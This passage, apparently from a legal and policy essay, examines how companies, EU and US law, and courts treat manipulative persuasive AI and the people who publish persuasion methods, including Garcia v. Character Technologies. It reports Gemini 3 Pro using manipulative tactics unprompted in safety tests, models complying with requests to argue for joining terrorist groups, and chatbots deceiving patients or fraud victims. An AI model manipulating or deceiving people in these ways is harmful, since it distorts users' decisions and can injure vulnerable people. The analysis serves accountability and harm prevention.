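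Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for manipulation. Google recruited 610 people through Prolific. Some talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments on the subject. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to sign a petition or donate. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it scored far below the threshold for a closer assessment. But it used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, even in simulated conversations without instructions to persuade.

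This is useful evidence that manipulation had not suddenly become more effective, but weaker evidence that the model was safe. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's removal of the category did not become the industry norm.

A company's list of tracked risks poorly predicts how its models behave. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things such as joining a terrorist group. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google's critical level for manipulation concerns how well a model can manipulate people, so a model that complies with such requests can still fall below it.

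### Publishing a method under company policies

OpenAI's and Google's policies do not cover publishing a method. OpenAI's policy applies to deployments, including the release of weights and new access to fine-tuning, while Google's applies to models during development and after release. A researcher at either company could describe a new re-ranking technique in a paper without triggering these policies, though the company might review the paper in some other way.

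Published methods should still affect how companies test their models. Google says it tries to evaluate a model with the additions that others are likely to build around it, and OpenAI says much the same about the risks it tracks. Since the re-ranking method is public, a realistic test of manipulation would include a re-ranker. The Gemini test, as Google describes it, used only instructions. Adding a re-ranker might have made little difference, because re-ranking helped commercial models only slightly in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but a company could find out at modest cost.

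These policies are also partly voluntary. Laws can require a company to publish a policy and follow it, but they usually leave much of its content to the company. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its policy by revising the document.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

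A fraud ring's chatbot would meet these conditions, but fraud was already a crime, and a regulator's fine is unlikely to deter the ring. The clinic whose chatbot exaggerates a treatment's benefits is a harder case. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, a provider need not have intended the harm. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's techniques were purposefully manipulative or deceptive, that they impaired patients' decisions, and that significant harm was at least likely. It is unclear whether using a scorer that selects exaggerations because they work would count as purposeful. Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference to good reasons would support the regulator's case, but the Act does not adopt it.

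The ban applies to people who supply or use an AI system, so it does not cover a paper about re-ranking. The Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption covers a university that builds a persuasive chatbot only to run an experiment, but not if the university later offers the chatbot to the public. A separate exemption covers research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not use it to try out a future sales chatbot on ordinary customers.

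Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act, but not from the ban on manipulation. Someone who posts a complete chatbot designed to deceive people into harmful decisions could break the law even if the chatbot is free. According to the recitals, developers of free tools and components, other than general-purpose models, should not have to meet the requirements aimed at others in the supply chain, but should be encouraged to document their work. For a scorer, that would mean stating that it ignores accuracy.

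The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, which the provider must assess and reduce. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which is why that category reappears in OpenAI's newer framework. The code focuses on the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, especially across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

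These rules rarely apply to method developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Re-ranking does not modify the model, and fine-tuning on a few thousand persuasive conversations uses a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Such fine-tuning could still change how the model treats people, so computing power, though convenient for regulators, is a poor measure of a persuasion method's effects.

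### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act penalizes companies but does not provide compensation for victims. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

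The directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product, and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It does not treat information as a product. The recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* exclude the contents of e-books and media files, as well as "the mere source code of software". The directive therefore does not cover a paper or a code listing published for others to read.

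The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product can be liable for a defect in it, but the volunteer or university that wrote it is not. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. A team that gives away a scorer but collects users' conversations to sell might therefore not be exempt.

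The blood-pressure method shows how the two laws treat different things that a team might supply.

| What the team supplies | The AI Act's ban on manipulation | The Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A free trained scorer, posted non-commercially | Applies only if the scorer is an AI system that itself meets the conditions | Does not apply to the team |
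| A scorer sold to a chatbot company | Applies only if the scorer is an AI system that itself meets the conditions | Can apply to the scorer as a component |
| A commercial chatbot for patients | Applies if the chatbot meets the conditions | Applies |

In the third row, both businesses could be liable. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable as well as the maker of the finished product. A component need not be physical, so a trained scorer could qualify as one.

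The directive is Europe's main new liability law for AI, but even when it applies, it covers only some kinds of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A patient who has a stroke after a chatbot talks them out of taking their tablets could claim, for example. The directive largely excludes the harm most often associated with persuasive chatbots, because it does not compensate purely financial losses such as £8,000 lost to an investment scam.

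The directive still allows such victims to bring claims under national law based on contract or fault, so a court could in principle hold a researcher liable for carelessly releasing a scorer. The victim would have to prove fault under rules that differ from country to country. The Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

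### US state laws

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must contribute to that incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

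California's SB 53 does not list persuasion, but the crimes it lists include theft by false pretence. This provision would probably cover a model that, acting on its own, tricked people out of more than $1 billion in one incident. It would usually not cover a fraud ring directing chatbots, because people would be in charge, and it would not cover political persuasion, however effective. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027 and also concentrate on catastrophic harm. None of the three laws regulates researchers who only publish persuasion methods.

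State laws on companion chatbots address the harms of persuasive dialogue much more directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. People injured by violations can sue. These duties fall on the company offering the chatbot, since it can see the conversations and change the service. Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or were not at fault.

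### Papers, code and free speech

A US law that banned papers on persuasive dialogue would be hard to defend under the First Amendment, which protects the publication of scientific information. Courts have extended much of that protection to source code.

The main cases concerned encryption software, which US export rules in the 1990s treated much like a weapon if the encryption was strong. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999, three judges of a federal appeals court ruled that this licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange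 ideas.

The protection is weaker for what code does when someone runs it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but found that the order was aimed at its ability to unlock the discs. A government could make a similar argument about a trained persuasion scorer, particularly one that people can run without understanding it, but would find it much harder to do so about the paper. Courts have not settled whether model weights, which hardly anyone can read as a message, count as speech.

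Free speech protections also limit private lawsuits. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and the court refused to hold the publisher liable for the book's errors. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a different court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help criminals. A researcher who publishes a persuasion method to help patients is much closer to the publisher of the mushroom guide, but one who wrote a guide for scammers could not count on the same protection.

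The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a journal can reject a paper and a university can tell employees to keep a scorer private. Public funders can also attach some conditions to grants, as they do in life science. Restrictions on persuasion research in the United States are therefore more likely to come from employers, publishers and funders than from a law against publication.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

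The best-known lawsuit over a dialogue system involved both the technology's developers and the company where they had built it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA and, according to the complaint, wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the start-up's model, and rehired both founders.

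Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023. He became deeply attached to a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and his mental health worsened. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, Google and the two founders, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims.

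In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of the defendants' arguments for dismissing the case on 21 May 2025. At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it decided only whether they would justify a claim if she could prove them. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

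Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court answered that the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. The court allowed the claim to proceed on Garcia's allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services.

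The court reasoned that if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, she had not shown that Google supplied a component. It compared this to an earlier case in which makers of generic drugs had copied the labels of brand-name drugs. The brand-name companies had not supplied a component just because other companies chose to use their wording. By the same reasoning, a team that publishes a re-ranking method has not supplied a component of a chatbot just because the chatbot uses that method.

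Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required her to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. The court thought Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed out that Google might have produced evidence that those problems were later fixed, which could have changed the result.

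On the question of help, the court contrasted Google's tailored services with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use a platform open to everyone. A published paper is also open to everyone, but a researcher who spends months adapting its method for a company they know is deceiving customers would be in a position more like the one Garcia described for Google.

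The defendants also argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive. The court agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. It doubted that a language model's words necessarily express anyone's choice to convey a message. It allowed the product liability claims where they arose from the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but did not treat the ideas and expressions within the app as a product. The ruling leaves operators in a weaker position than researchers, because a paper on persuasive dialogue plainly expresses its writers' ideas.

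The ruling covered the founders in much less detail. They argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and the judge let Garcia gather evidence on this before they could raise the argument again. Besides relying on what they had invented, Garcia alleged that they had personally coded much of Character.AI's model and controlled the company. The court never decided whether someone who devises a dialogue method but leaves its use to others would have any legal responsibility to its users.

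In January 2026, Garcia and the defendants told the court that they had agreed to settle, but did not disclose the terms. No jury heard the evidence. The court's reasoning on components and speech does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it. The decision on Google, which one of Garcia's lawyers called "historic" according to Law360, only let a claim go forward. Google always maintained that it had not designed or managed any part of the app.

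### Publishers after *Garcia*

Negligence is the least settled legal question for a researcher who only publishes. The Florida court held that a duty can arise when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others, but only if they are in a position to control that risk. The publisher of a method can't add age checks or shut a character down, as Character Technologies could. But publishers do control what they release, and a court might treat a team that posted a scorer trained on fraud victims' conversations differently from one that described re-ranking. Even then, the victim would have to show that the scorer contributed to the loss, and the fraudster's crime might break the chain of causation between the publication and the harm.

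Later lawsuits have done little to clarify what the inventor of a method owes when someone else builds the product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had built both the model and the product, so the court does not have to decide that question.

In internal research, Google's employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words, and Garcia used those warnings as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to study how its chatbot manipulates people, or a university team to leave fraud out of its ethics statement. That would be poor advice for a team that only publishes. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of a particular wrong, and a general warning that scammers might use a method is not evidence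 that the team knew of any particular scam. In a negligence case, the warning would be evidence that the team foresaw the risk, but also that it told readers about it.
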